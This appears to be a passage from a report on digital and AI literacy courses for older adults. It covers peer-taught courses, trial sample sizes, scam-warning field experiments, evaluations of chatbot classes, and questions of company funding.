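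| Course | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught by peers | 2.09 | 3.72 | 1.63 |
| Intergenerational | 2.41 | 3.91 | 1.50 |
| Online | 4.13 | 4.83 | 0.70 |

The peer and intergenerational courses did not differ significantly. With so few people, that is very weak evidence that they were equally good. The online learners gained least, but they started above where the others finished, so they probably had less to learn. The project did not assign people to courses at random.

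The Italian ACTIVE-IT project measured what people did with their phones as well as what they said about them. Two male volunteers taught smartphone use to 32 people in three groups near Milan, and teachers and learners were all aged 65 or over. One teacher already ran a basic computer course for his peers, and the other had taught digital topics at work before he retired. The ten weekly 90-minute lessons covered email, online accounts, payments, public services and healthcare. An app recorded which kinds of apps participants used, from a month before the course until a month after it.

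*Implementing a peer-to-peer digital literacy course for older adults* (Pizzul and Caliandro, 2025) reports a clear improvement in participants' digital competence, based on their survey answers. They did not use their phones more overall, but they used apps for public transport, medical services and navigation more often. Attitudes to technology, stress about technology and life satisfaction did not change. Participants used shopping apps less, although two of the ten lessons covered online payments and shopping. The lessons may have made them more careful with their money, or they may have needed to buy less.

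It is hard to know how much of this the course caused. University of Milano Bicocca's *Older People, New Needs, and Possible Solutions*, the project's entry in a trial register, confirms there was no control group. Monitoring ran from February to June, and people may use transport and navigation apps more when the weather improves. The participants were also already attending the same organisation's computer classes, so they were not beginners.

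Studies with control groups show that simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Wale and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of digital courses for people aged 60 and over, only three of them randomised. One South Korean study of 104 people compared a programme that brought older and younger people together with a control group. Participants in the programme improved on several measures, but confidence was the only one that rose reliably more than in the control group. In another study, confidence rose significantly among people who had no lessons but not among those who did.

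Of the 21 studies in the review, 15 measured digital literacy, and all 15 found some improvement. But Wale and colleagues warn that all 21 had flaws and may have been too small. The studies had 5 to 381 participants. The largest, the MediaWise trial, was also the only one designed to teach people to detect online deception.

Courses may also raise confidence more reliably than skill. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Digital Health Literacy Interventions in Older Adults*, combined seven studies with 710 people. Comparing learners only with themselves before the courses, they found that confidence in finding and using online health information rose by 1.15 standard deviations and knowledge by 0.93. The estimated gain in skills was 0.77, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance. A learner who became more confident without getting better at checking answers might follow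 more of a chatbot's wrong ones.

Younger teachers can succeed too. In *Impact of a culturally adapted digital literacy intervention on older people*, university students taught people aged 60 and over, whose digital literacy improved more than a control group's (r = 0.27, 56 people in total). The teaching did not directly improve health literacy.

Morueta and others compared 74 people in workshops led by older volunteers with 275 in conventional workshops. Participants viewed the volunteers' workshops more favourably. But the volunteers had been trained to teach and the conventional instructors had not, so the training may explain the result better than the volunteers' age.

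Vazquez, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Individualistic Versus Collaborative Learning in an eHealth Literacy Intervention for Older Adults*, studied older people learning alongside peers rather than being taught by one. They randomly assigned 466 people aged 60 to 96 to learn alone or in groups of two or three who shared a computer. Everyone used the same kind of tutorial, which taught them to find health information on MedlinePlus and judge its quality. After four weeks, all five outcomes had improved, with little difference between people who learned alone and those who learned together.

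Six months later, confidence, knowledge and basic computer skills had fallen. People's skills at searching for information and evaluating websites, the two outcomes closest to checking a chatbot's answer, had not fallen significantly. That is promising, but far fewer people seem to have taken part in the six-month analysis, so it could have missed a decline. Beginners kept their computer skills better if they had learned alone, and experienced users did so if they had learned together. A beginner sharing a computer may watch someone else do the work, so a peer educator should make sure each learner gets a turn at the keyboard.

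### How many learners a trial would need

Most of these studies could have missed a worthwhile effect. The number of people a trial needs in each arm (the taught group or the comparison group) is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a true effect of size d. For d = 0.2, the formula gives 392 people per arm. An effect of 0.2 is modest, in that the average learner would do better than about 58% of people who had not taken the course. But it is a realistic target, since the Hungarian exercise for young adults had an effect of 0.22 after four weeks.

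The formula assumes that each person's result is independent of everyone else's. In a class it is not, because ten people who share a good teacher will all tend to do well. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in results that lies between classes. Trials allow for it by multiplying the sample by:

1 + (class size − 1) × intraclass correlation

With classes of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45. The trial needs about 570 people (57 classes) per arm, or 1,140 in total. If a fifth of recruits dropped out, it would have to recruit about 1,425.

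Peer teaching could increase the number of people a trial needs, because the quality of the teachers may vary widely. With a correlation of 0.10, the trial would need about 745 people per arm. The number also rises if each teacher takes several classes. If the similarity comes from the teacher and each one teaches three classes of ten, learners effectively belong to groups of 30, and the trial needs about 960 per arm. But it would need 32 teachers instead of 57, which might matter more to an organiser who cannot find volunteers.

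The same formula shows what effects existing studies could detect. Two more studies are useful for comparison. *Effectiveness of peer counseling, social engagement, and combination interventions* (Carandang, Shibanuma and colleagues, 2020) compared four groups of older people in the Philippines without randomising them. *Effects of social support interventions on depressive symptoms and quality of life* describes an American trial by Conwell and others, which randomly assigned 369 people aged 60 to 97 to a group that received visits and calls from a peer companion or a group that did not. The figures below assume equal groups where the exact numbers are unknown and make no allowance for classes or dropouts, so they overstate the studies' ability to detect effects.

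| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ICTskills4All, peer and intergenerational courses | About 13 | 1.10 |
| Carandang and colleagues, peer counselling and control | 65 and 68 | 0.49 |
| Joo, peers and non-peers | About 75 | 0.46 |
| Conwell and others, companions and no companions | About 185 | 0.29 |
| Vazquez and colleagues, learning together and alone | 233 | 0.26 |

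ICTskills4All could have detected only a very large difference between peer and intergenerational teaching. The larger studies come closer to what is needed, but Conwell and others tested companionship, and Vazquez and colleagues tested ways of learning rather than kinds of teacher.

A trial could recruit fewer people by testing everyone before the course. If scores before and after the course have a correlation of 0.5, adjusting for the first score cuts the required sample by about a quarter, to roughly 430 per arm. A short quiz would make this reduction smaller, so learners would need to judge many chatbot answers in each test.

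Showing that peers teach better than professionals would be much harder than showing that their course is better than nothing. If the true difference were 0.10, the trial would need about 2,270 people per arm. A more practical aim is to show that peers are not much worse. If peers and professionals teach equally well, 570 people per arm would give an 80% chance of ruling out a disadvantage for peers of 0.2 or more. Both groups would have to teach the same lesson, or the trial would again be unable to separate the effect of the teacher from that of the course.

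Large charities already reach enough people for a trial of this size. Age UK (2026) reports that its Digital Champions, staff and volunteers, gave 4,118 older people direct help with digital skills between June 2024 and November 2025. A trial with 1,140 participants would need just over a quarter of that number. A charity could compare the course with no course by randomly choosing which classes start now and which start three months later, then testing both groups before the later classes begin.

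## Field experiments in which older people are warned about scams

A charity that ran such a trial would still need to find out what learners do when they don't think they are being watched. Fraud researchers test this by warning people about scams, waiting days or weeks, and then phoning them with a fake scam. In one of these experiments, older volunteers gave the warnings, which makes it the closest existing test of peer advice that measured what people did afterwards.

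### The call-centre experiment

AARP has long used older volunteers to phone people fraudsters are likely to target. The FBI, which helped train some of the volunteers, reported in 2004 that they had made more than 120,000 calls. The volunteers used a one-page script to tell people not to send money or give personal details to callers they didn't know. The script also listed warning signs, such as an offer to send a courier to collect a cheque.

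AARP tested warning calls in 2003. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) reports that volunteers reached 119 people whose names were on call sheets the FBI had seized from fraudsters. The volunteers warned a randomly chosen group about telemarketing fraud and asked the others questions about television. Within five days, a caller tried a fraudulent sales pitch on everyone, and it was significantly less effective on those who had been warned.

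Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tested the same idea on 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as past fraud victims. Elderly volunteers from AARP's call centre warned some of them about a scam involving government grants and others about a different scam. A control group talked about their television preferences instead.

Two or four weeks later, a research assistant phoned participants and told them that they qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that a company would charge $279 to help them apply. According to Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020), in *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, the assistant had worked as a professional telemarketer, and the researchers had not asked participants for consent beforehand. Participants therefore had little reason to suspect a test. The caller asked them to accept a package containing information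 and an invoice, whereas a real fraudster would have asked for a bank account number immediately.

The researchers sorted the responses into unequivocal acceptance, sceptical acceptance, ambivalent refusal and unequivocal refusal. Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* reports that both warnings made unequivocal acceptance less common than in the control group. The grant warning also led more people to refuse unequivocally, while the warning about a different scam led more people to accept the package sceptically. The grant warning worked only at two weeks, but the warning about a different scam still worked at four weeks.

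People who accepted a package might not have paid the $279, and some of the sceptics might have thrown the invoice away. But the experiment recorded a decision that people believed was real, which few of the trials of digital courses did.

The control group also had a friendly chat with a volunteer, so the difference must come from the warnings rather than the chat itself. But because every participant spoke to an older volunteer, the experiment can't show whether the volunteers' age mattered. The call centre may be worth copying even if peers are no more persuasive than anyone else. AARP reports that about two dozen volunteers in Denver and Seattle completed 131,733 calls in 2015 with a yearly grant of $200,000, or about $1.50 a call.

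### Why the less specific warning might last longer

Surprisingly, the effect of a warning about a different scam outlasted that of a warning about grant scams, the kind used in the mock call. This may be because people warned about grant scams could recognise the call by its details, but only while they remembered them. People warned about a different scam could resist the call only if they had drawn a wider lesson, such as that strangers who promise money and ask for a fee are probably lying. People tend to forget details sooner than the gist. If this explanation is right, it is a reason to prefer technique-based inoculation to the issue-based kind.

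However, people who heard the grant warning could also have drawn the same wider lesson. Everyone received the same mock pitch, so the two warnings differed in content as well as in how closely they matched the pitch, and one may simply have been better written.

The groups were also fairly small. Three types of call and two delays make six groups, or about 149 people in each if the researchers divided them equally. If around half the people in each group accepted, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting that one warning's effect had faded more than the other's only if the gap was about 23 percentage points or more. Small experiments that do detect a difference tend to overestimate it. AARP's earlier test can't settle whether the effects fade at different rates, because its follow-up calls came within five days.

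The warning whose effect lasted also had the milder effect, making people more sceptical but no more likely to refuse outright. An organiser may have other reasons to prefer general lessons, but this experiment is not a good reason to expect their effects to last a month.

### Lessons about fraudsters' tactics

Some later trials taught people general tactics from the start. *Understanding and Combating Investment Fraud* (Kieffer and Mottola, 2016) describes a 90-minute workshop that taught people to recognise high-pressure sales tactics and to check sellers and investments independently. Three days later, a telemarketer rang participants and offered to send information about an oil and gas investment. The offer was accepted by 18% of those who had attended, compared with 36% of people who had signed up for the following week's workshop. Because both groups had signed up, motivation is less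 likely to explain the difference, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to a week. The three-day follow-up was also too short to show whether the effect lasted.

In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) followed people for longer and included genuine investments. They randomly assigned 1,976 US adults (average age 54) to watch a three-minute video, read the same material as text, or have no lesson. The lesson covered five scam tactics, including promises of huge returns and false urgency. Three months later, half of those who had been given the lesson received it again in the other format. Participants rated how likely they would be to invest in each opportunity if they had the money.

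| Willingness to invest (1–10) | No lesson | Text only | Video only | Lesson and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, straight after the lesson | 5.41 | 3.03 | 3.21 | – |
| Genuine, straight after the lesson | 5.14 | 4.51 | 4.80 | – |
| Fraudulent, six months later | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Genuine, six months later | 4.8 | 4.5–4.8 | 4.5–4.8 | 4.6 |

At first, the lessons cut interest in the fraudulent investments by over 40% and in the genuine one by about 12% (text) or 7% (video), so people had become much better at telling them apart but also slightly more suspicious in general. By six months, only those who had received the reminder were still warier of fraud than the control group, and none of the groups was reliably warier of genuine investments. But even they once again found the fraudulent offers more attractive than the genuine ones.

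The reminder may have mattered less than it seems. People who received it had last seen the lesson three months before the final test, and the others six months before. Burke and colleagues did not test anyone at three months, so the effect of a single lesson might have lasted that long without a reminder. Changing the format was probably sensible, since CREST's *Psychological manipulation* warns that repeating the same message can be ineffective or even counterproductive, and recommends varying the materials.

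The reminder barely helped the third of participants who scored lowest on tests of cognitive ability. Six months later, those in this group who had only read the text gave lower estimates of their own risk of losing money on a fraudulent investment than similar people who had had no lesson. The video had no such effect. A course that relied on printed handouts might therefore fail to help some of the learners who need it most.

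### Warnings that people forget or never notice

The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, helped to lead the Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group, which wrote *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024). The group found so little research on scam warnings that it also drew on health campaigns. It concluded that people quickly forget warnings and that reminders help. In one small study, people who had received a leaflet about technical-support scams and an ID holder with a warning on it were no better at avoiding a staged scam two weeks later. More than half complied with the caller, although this meant reading out or entering a number from the back of the ID in that holder.

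People may also fail to recall a warning when they need it. Daiku and colleagues cite a Japanese police survey in which 70.7% of scam victims already knew about the method the fraudster used on them. In their own experiment, 162 adults aged 18 to 65 learned either about an invented trick, in which white letters on a black background make readers gullible, or about something unrelated. They then read an advertisement for bottled water printed in white on black. The warning made careful readers more suspicious of the advertiser, but it had no clear effect on people who were doing sums while they read.

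Distraction may matter less with chatbots, because no caller is demanding an immediate decision. The woman with the sore knee can leave the answer on her screen while she finds the leaflet. But a calm answer may not remind her of the warning.

A mass message may be even less effective. Jensen and colleagues examined a warning that a Danish bank sent through its online banking portal in September 2020, mainly to clients over 40. They compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other clients and found no evidence that the message reduced fraud. Unlike the other researchers, they counted real fraud instead of responses to a test. But clients may not have read the message, whereas the call centre's volunteers spoke to people directly.

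The Advisory Group's committee also advises on how to word a warning. In AARP's 2003 research, telling people to picture someone in a black ski mask at the door whenever the phone rang did not protect them, but people who made their own plan for ending a sales call responded less to a later pitch. A chatbot course could likewise ask learners to decide whom they would call about a medicine and write down the number.

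Repeating a false claim to correct it is riskier. The committee cites an experiment in which older adults who had repeatedly heard false claims came to remember them as true. After the bus-pass lesson, a learner might remember only that there was a Form BP7. The teacher could reduce this risk by ending with the correct information, that passes renew automatically, and leaving it on the board.

### Catching scam emails and rejecting genuine ones

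In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) recruited 106 adults aged 18 to 34 and 108 aged 54 to 81 (average age 70). One group was given a lesson that listed warning signs, such as misspellings, urgency and requests to click on a link. A second group read the same list and practised finding the signs in three scam emails. A control group had no lesson. Participants judged 24 emails, half scams and half genuine, before the lesson and another 24 straight after it.

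| Ages 54–81 | Genuine emails judged correctly, before and after | Scam emails judged correctly, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 62%, 60% | 71%, 68% |
| Reading only | 59%, 50% | 73%, 80% |
| Reading and practice | 56%, 45% | 70%, 77% |

Several of these changes could individually have been due to chance, but the overall pattern was clear in both age groups. The lessons made people more willing to call any email a scam (response bias) without making them better at telling scams from genuine emails (discrimination). Both lessons also made people more confident in their judgements.

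Alberts and colleagues suggest that the extra caution may protect people from fraud. That is plausible if ignoring a genuine email does little harm, but some of the emails they used were security messages, and a person who ignores a real warning from a bank can lose money too. Whether the caution helps overall also depends on how common scams are. Older participants who had practised went from 63% correct to 61% when half the emails were scams. If only 10% were scams, the same error rates for each type of email would lower their accuracy from about 57% to 48%.

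The choice of warning signs may explain why this lesson did worse than the one on investment fraud. Many genuine emails contain a link and ask for a prompt reply, but a reputable broker is unlikely to promise huge returns. Participants also practiced only on scam emails, so they couldn't learn what a genuine email with a suspicious feature looks like. A chatbot lesson that told learners to distrust confident answers would have the same weakness.

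### Why refusing is a poor measure for chatbots

The call-centre experiment contained no genuine offers, so every refusal was correct and the researchers could not tell good judgement from general suspicion. The same is true of other mock scams. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* reports that 68.5% of people contacted about a supposed breach of their retirement accounts did not engage. The sample was 644 people with an average age of 85.6, according to Scimex's *How vulnerable are older people to online scams?* Some presumably recognised the scam, but others may ignore every stranger who contacts them.

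This hardly matters for protection against telephone fraud. The volunteers could give people a simple rule, never to send money to a caller they don't know, and someone who follows it loses very little. If the call might be genuine, she can hang up and ring the organisation on its published number. The equivalent rule for chatbots, never to act on an answer, would protect people from every error but also deprive them of every correct answer. If 90 out of 100 answers are right, someone who followed this rule would make 10 good decisions, compared with 87.5 for the untrained learner in the earlier example.

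The four response categories would also mean something different when applied to chatbot answers. Accepting a fraudster's package sceptically is at best a partial success, because the recipient still gets an invoice. But a course on chatbots may be right to teach people to accept an answer about medicines provisionally and then call the pharmacist. Refusing outright, the best response to the mock scam, would be a mistake whenever the chatbot was right.

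Researchers could still borrow the delayed, unannounced test. A month after a course, they could ask learners to plan an outing using a chatbot that gives mostly correct details and some wrong ones, and record which details the learners acted on, checked or ignored. The researchers would have to choose harmless errors, such as the wrong closing time for a museum, and correct them before anyone set out. Learners would also need to agree in advance to a later test, without knowing when it would come.

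## Evaluations of AI courses now running for older people

Thousands of older people have taken courses on AI, but no programme is known to have given its learners a delayed, unannounced test. Most programmes count their participants, and some ask them how confident they feel.

HelpAge International's *An inclusive digital future for older people* (2026) describes a pilot that the charity, two of its member organisations and the consulting firm EY led in four parts of India. In Singapore, the SG Digital Office, a government body, runs neighbourhood classes with a social organisation, and Xinhua's *Inside an AI class for seniors in Singapore* (2026) reports on one of them. OpenAI and OATS, AARP's technology-training service, launched free ChatGPT workshops in ten US cities in September 2026. Ireland has an Age-Friendly AI programme in its libraries. The fullest evaluation, Donaldson and Lyon's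 *Digital Champion Programme (Cohort 2)* (2026), covers the help with general digital skills that Age UK and its local partners gave older people in England and Wales over 18 months.

| Programme | Who teaches or helps | Learners | Who runs it | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpAge pilot, India | Eight Digital Champions and 40 village volunteers | 4,137 in 110 villages | HelpAge International, two member organisations and EY | Number who completed it |
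| Singapore class | A volunteer aged 72 and three Digital Ambassadors | 16 | SG Digital Office and a social organisation | Attendance |
| ChatGPT workshops, United States | OpenAI facilitators and mentors | 1,000 planned | OpenAI and OATS | Number of places |
| Digital Champions, England and Wales | 284 staff and volunteers | 4,118 | Age UK and 15 local partners | Attendance, interviews and surveys, with no control group |

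### Which of the teachers are peers

Raymond Kan, 72, who taught the Singapore class, is the clearest example of a peer educator. He joined the programme as a learner in 2025 and later began teaching as a volunteer. The SG Digital Office also trains Digital Ambassadors, who help people one at a time or in small groups. Many are older adults who first learned to use the tools themselves, though any younger ones are not strictly peers.

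David Lee, an ambassador aged 69, remembers a learner in their 70s saying, "If you can do it, I should be able to as well." Supporters of peer education hope for this effect. Kan gives another reason to prefer a teacher his own age. He says his son, who manages IT at a bank, explains things too fast because he knows them well and forgets that his father is older.

Most of Age UK's champions were not peers. Only 23% (about 65 people) were over 64, while 45% of the learners who gave their age were 76 or older. A lower age threshold, such as 50, would count more of the champions as peers. But an 80-year-old who has never used a keyboard may see a 66-year-old retired programmer as an expert rather than a peer.

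Age UK's staff looked for patience and empathy in volunteers, and did not think age mattered most. They found that retired technology professionals and people used to helping relatives with their devices did especially well. Some local partners also used students. One learner, Susan, enjoyed the students' company, but they sometimes couldn't see why she found a step difficult, and her lessons stopped during exams and holidays.

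OpenAI Academy's *AI Skills Jam for Older Adults* (2026) invites people in Miami to learn from "mentors and peers". The peers are the other participants, and the teachers are facilitators and mentors trained by OpenAI. In the Indian pilot, someone of any age could be a "Digital Champion" or "village volunteer", so the titles alone don't make it peer education.

### What the courses teach about wrong answers

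Kan began with two pictures of an animal somewhere between a cat and a dog, and told the class that no such animal exists. Later he asked them to open Meta AI, the chatbot inside WhatsApp, and ask for the ten best places in Singapore for chicken rice. The learners compared lists, and one said she had never heard of a dish the chatbot suggested. Kan then asked where the information came from. Nobody answered, so he explained that AI gathers it from the internet and told them, "you have to verify it".

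Chicken rice was a clever choice because Kan's learners know a lot about it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were better at telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones when they were more confident in their own answer. But as Kan pointed out, people disagree about what good food is, so the class could not find out whether the chatbot was right. If they had asked when a particular stall closes, they could have checked the answer by calling the stall.

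His explanation was also incomplete. A chatbot can write something that is not on any website, like the form number in the bus-pass lesson. A learner who thinks that every answer comes from a web page may assume that someone has published what the chatbot wrote. Xinhua does not mention any practice in checking answers, so the learners may have left knowing that they should verify them but not how.

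The Miami workshop scheduled 35 minutes for "AI Foundations & Safety," an hour for ChatGPT exercises and another hour for optional practice. In Money Talks News' *OpenAI Launches Road Tour to Educate Older Americans on AI* (2026), a company spokesman said the aim was for people to use ChatGPT "confidently and safely" to spot scams.

With that aim, learners use the chatbot to check what somebody else says, whereas in the bus-pass lesson they check what the chatbot says. This could protect people, because asking ChatGPT about a text message makes them pause before acting on it. But if ChatGPT tells them that a fraudulent message looks genuine, they may be more willing to pay than if they had never asked.

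OpenAI's *Partnering with AARP to help keep older adults safe online* (2025) calls ChatGPT a "second pair of eyes" but warns that it does not replace personal judgement or basic precautions, such as not clicking on links. A workshop could illustrate this warning with a scam that ChatGPT missed and a real message that it wrongly called a scam. Learners would then have to ring the bank on its published number to find out whether each message was real.

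Money Talks News reports that 1.9% of ChatGPT users over 64 ask it about possible scams in an average week, compared with about 3% of those aged 45 to 64. A rise in the first figure wouldn't be enough to show success, because the figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT was right or whether people followed its advice when it was.

OATS teaches a wider range of topics. Its *Empowering Older Adults through Accessible Technology* lists ten classes for people aged 60 and over, including "AI and Disinformation" and "Is That AI?", which should help people notice faked pictures and voices. But as with the inoculation videos, learning to spot deception is little help with a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

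HelpAge International lists unreliable advice among the risks of AI, along with misinformation, scams and bias. It says older people need both the confidence to use AI and the judgement to decide when and how to use it. This goal is close to calibrated reliance, but the number of people who completed the pilot can't show whether they reached it.

### What volunteers can keep up

Donaldson and Lyon do not mention AI or chatbots. The closest their evaluation comes is a worker's account of spending five minutes showing a wheelchair user how to make phone calls through Alexa, which the worker said "absolutely changed her life". The evaluation is still useful to anyone planning a chatbot course because it shows what happens when a charity relies on volunteers to teach technology.

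Donaldson and Lyon spoke to 43 learners, about 1% of those who received help. They interviewed 21 early on and ten towards the end, and the other 12 joined focus groups. There was no control group, so nobody can tell how much these people would have learned anyway, and those who had enjoyed the sessions may have been more willing to talk about them. Donaldson and Lyon also wanted to know whether people were still using technology six to 12 months later, but much of the evidence comes from staff and volunteers, who had reason to hope that they were.

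Learners' confidence rose but was easily shaken, often by software updates. People woke up to a screen that looked different and assumed they had broken something. One coordinator described learners who left "perfectly happy" and came back a week later because of an update. In class, Kan's slide showed a purple-blue ring that a couple couldn't find on their phones, because an update had turned it into a circle of purple leaves.

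A chatbot course would have this problem in two ways, because a new version can move the buttons and also change which questions the chatbot gets wrong. Learners will come back for help with the buttons, but nothing on the screen will show that the errors have changed.

Age UK's staff came to regard return visits as normal. They told learners that they could come back, and several staff thought this encouraged people to try more things on their own. If this is right, a course that ends after six weeks with a certificate may lose much of its value soon afterwards. For a chatbot course, a monthly drop-in session would let learners check answers they were unsure about with a volunteer. It could also serve as the booster that inoculation researchers recommend.

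Return visits take up volunteers' time, though, which was always short. Age UK's partners recruited 284 champions (possibly including some staff) against a target of 180 volunteers, but Donaldson and Lyon still name volunteer recruitment and capacity as the main limit on the programme's size. Preparing new volunteers took longer than expected, some could not travel, and some coordinators gave each one only a few learners to avoid exhausting them. In one area, people lost interest when faced with a wait of up to seven weeks.

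The programme's targets made the shortage worse by rewarding new learners more than returning ones. One coordinator had to stop an outreach worker from visiting an existing client because "we've got to get new people in".

Age UK's programme helped 14 or 15 learners for every champion over 18 months, while the Indian pilot had 86 for every champion or village volunteer. These ratios are not directly comparable, because Age UK often helped people individually, sometimes in their own homes, and many had serious health problems. But with 86 learners per helper, a programme probably can't give each of them much help when an update moves a button. Lee thinks learners are already doing well if they absorb 30% to 40% of a 45-minute lesson, and he once needed about 20 sessions to teach a man with mild Alzheimer's disease to send a sticker.

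Volunteers did not need much technical knowledge to help with these basic tasks. One coordinator thought that anyone who could turn on a phone, adjust the volume and set an alarm could do the job. This should make it easier to recruit older volunteers, but those who teach people to use chatbots also need to know how to check an answer.

More online training might not close that gap. Only about half of the volunteers had been offered the programme's e-learning before they started, and one found it difficult and gave up. Volunteers gained confidence from watching an experienced champion at work and having someone to ask. Someone new to teaching people about chatbots could learn the same way, by sitting in on a few classes and then teaching one while the experienced teacher watched for mistakes in what they said about the chatbot's answers.

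### What a rise in confidence can mean

Clare, an Age UK learner, had been scammed twice and was "terrified" of the internet. After six group sessions, she was banking online, learning to pay in a cheque without visiting a branch, and planning to try the National Health Service app. She said she was "a lot more confident".

This is good for Clare if she has also learned to recognise a fraudulent message, but otherwise it gives her more ways to lose money. She would sound equally confident in an interview either way. Confidence is a different outcome from good judgement, though it still matters because people who are too frightened to open an app can't benefit from it.

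A person may be confident that she can use a chatbot, that its answers are right, or that she would notice if they were wrong. Most courses for beginners aim to build the first kind of confidence. Answers to a survey question such as "How confident do you feel using AI?" could reflect all three at once.

Even when researchers ask a precise question, reporting only the average can hide whether learners have become better at telling right chatbot answers from wrong ones. Suppose two learners each see ten chatbot answers, nine of them right, and say how sure they are that each is correct. Before the course, both are 50% sure of every answer. Afterwards, the first is 75% sure of all ten, while the second is 80% sure of the right answers and 30% sure of the wrong one. Average confidence has risen to 75% for both, but only the second learner can now tell the wrong answer from the others, and the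 first will probably act on it.

Confidence also affects how often people use a chatbot, and therefore how many wrong answers they get. Suppose the untrained learner from the earlier example asks two questions a week. Over ten weeks she gets 20 answers, two of them wrong, and acts on an average of 1.6 of the wrong ones. She then takes Course B, which makes her half as likely to accept a wrong answer, and becomes confident enough to ask 20 questions a week.

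| Over ten weeks | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 20 | 17 | 1.6 |
| More confident, with better judgement | 200 | 167 | 8 |
| More confident, with the same judgement as before | 200 | 171 | 16 |

Her reliance is much better calibrated after Course B, but she acts on five times as many wrong answers. Whether she is better off depends on what she asks. Another 150 useful answers about recipes and bus routes may be worth a few wasted trips, but they would not make up for taking a dangerous mixture of medicines. Teaching people which answers to check is therefore more important in a course that raises confidence, because the course will lead them to see more answers.

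Self-rated knowledge has some of the same problems. OATS gave learners an "AI Knowledge Assessment" at the start and end of its grant to track their understanding and confidence. It covered their knowledge, attitudes and use of AI. Most programmes do less, but OATS's account of the grant gives no scores. People with higher self-ratings caught more wrong answers in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, so self-ratings have some value, but a class might raise them just by making AI terms familiar.

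Age UK's experience suggests one reason programmes so rarely test judgement. About half or more of the champions who answered a survey had never used most of the programme's assessment forms. Some did not know about them, and others thought starting with a form would make an anxious learner more anxious. A test of how well learners judge chatbot answers would need to look like part of the lesson. In the bus-pass lesson, for example, learners could write down their choices before hearing which answers were right, and the teacher could collect the sheets.

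The pilot in India had 4,137 people, enough for a randomised trial. With about 38 learners in each village and an intraclass correlation as high as 0.10, a trial would need about 1,830 people per group, or 3,660 in total, to detect an effect of 0.2. HelpAge and its partners could have chosen half the villages at random to start later. Each of the eight champions would have had to work in both groups of villages, so that one unusually good champion did not make the course look better than it was.

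### When AI companies pay for the lessons

OATS received $450,000 in 2024 from a $2 million fund set up by OpenAI and Microsoft. It used the money to develop its ten AI classes, some of which it offers in Spanish, Chinese and Vietnamese as well as English, and to produce two videos and a guide to AI for older adults. OpenAI has since extended the partnership to include grants for local organisations and a yearly national survey of how older adults use AI.

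A company could use lessons to find customers. Everyone who attends the Miami workshop gets ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, free for 12 months. OpenAI presents this as a gift, and learners do need a chatbot to practise at home. But a year is long enough to form a habit, and after that they must pay to keep Plus. If the free version makes more mistakes, those who don't pay will be left with a less accurate chatbot than the one they learned to judge.

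A more serious worry is what the lessons leave out. A company has good reason to teach people to catch errors, because customers who come to harm may leave or sue. It has much less reason to teach them when not to use a chatbot at all, such as when checking bus timetables. It also doesn't gain from showing learners that a rival's chatbot answers health questions more accurately.

OpenAI's measures of success may also influence the course. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026) reports more than 250 events and more than four million people engaging with the academy's material. These figures don't measure whether learners trust ChatGPT's answers too readily.

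Some evidence suggests that the grant has not turned OATS's classes into advertisements. Two of the ten classes have ChatGPT in their titles, but another teaches Google's Gemini, even though Google did not contribute to the grant. The results of MediaWise for Seniors are also mildly reassuring, because its learners did well even though Facebook funded it. However, MediaWise taught people to check what they read and did not aim to make them confident Facebook users.

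The strongest argument for company money is that lessons cost money even when volunteers teach them. Age UK's funding was due to end after 18 months. Twelve of its 15 local partners found enough money for another four months, and only about half had firm plans to continue in some form after that. One coordinator said that communities would have "nothing to fall back on". Demand does not cover the costs if learners pay nothing. EY (2026) quotes Senior Planet, the OATS programme that runs the classes, as saying that its free AI lessons are consistently among its most popular.

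Public bodies also provide lessons, including the government body behind Singapore's classes. In the United States, Times Republican's *AI for tech challenged seniors* (2026) describes a free three-hour course for people aged 60 and over, offered by a county extension office through Iowa State University. The advertisement invited people to research their health information. But these examples don't show that public bodies would replace OATS's classes if the companies withdrew, and a charity offered $450,000 has to compare it with the money it would otherwise have.

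The choice is easier if the funder does not control the content or the test. OpenAI's new trainer programme is a small step in that direction. It prepares staff from schools and community groups to lead sessions, though they still teach OpenAI's curriculum and must pass its assessment. Trainers also learn to help people evaluate results, which could mean practising on wrong answers. If OATS offered its older learners a similar scheme, some could become peer educators, as Kan did.

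OpenAI could pay an independent university to write the test questions, using right and wrong answers from ChatGPT and its rivals, and agree in advance that the results would be published whatever they were. Poynter's donation to the laboratory that evaluated MediaWise is a loose precedent. OpenAI plans a longer tour next year, with a mobile centre visiting rural and urban communities. At each stop, the university could randomly assign half of the people who sign up to take the test before their workshop and the other half to take it a month afterwards.
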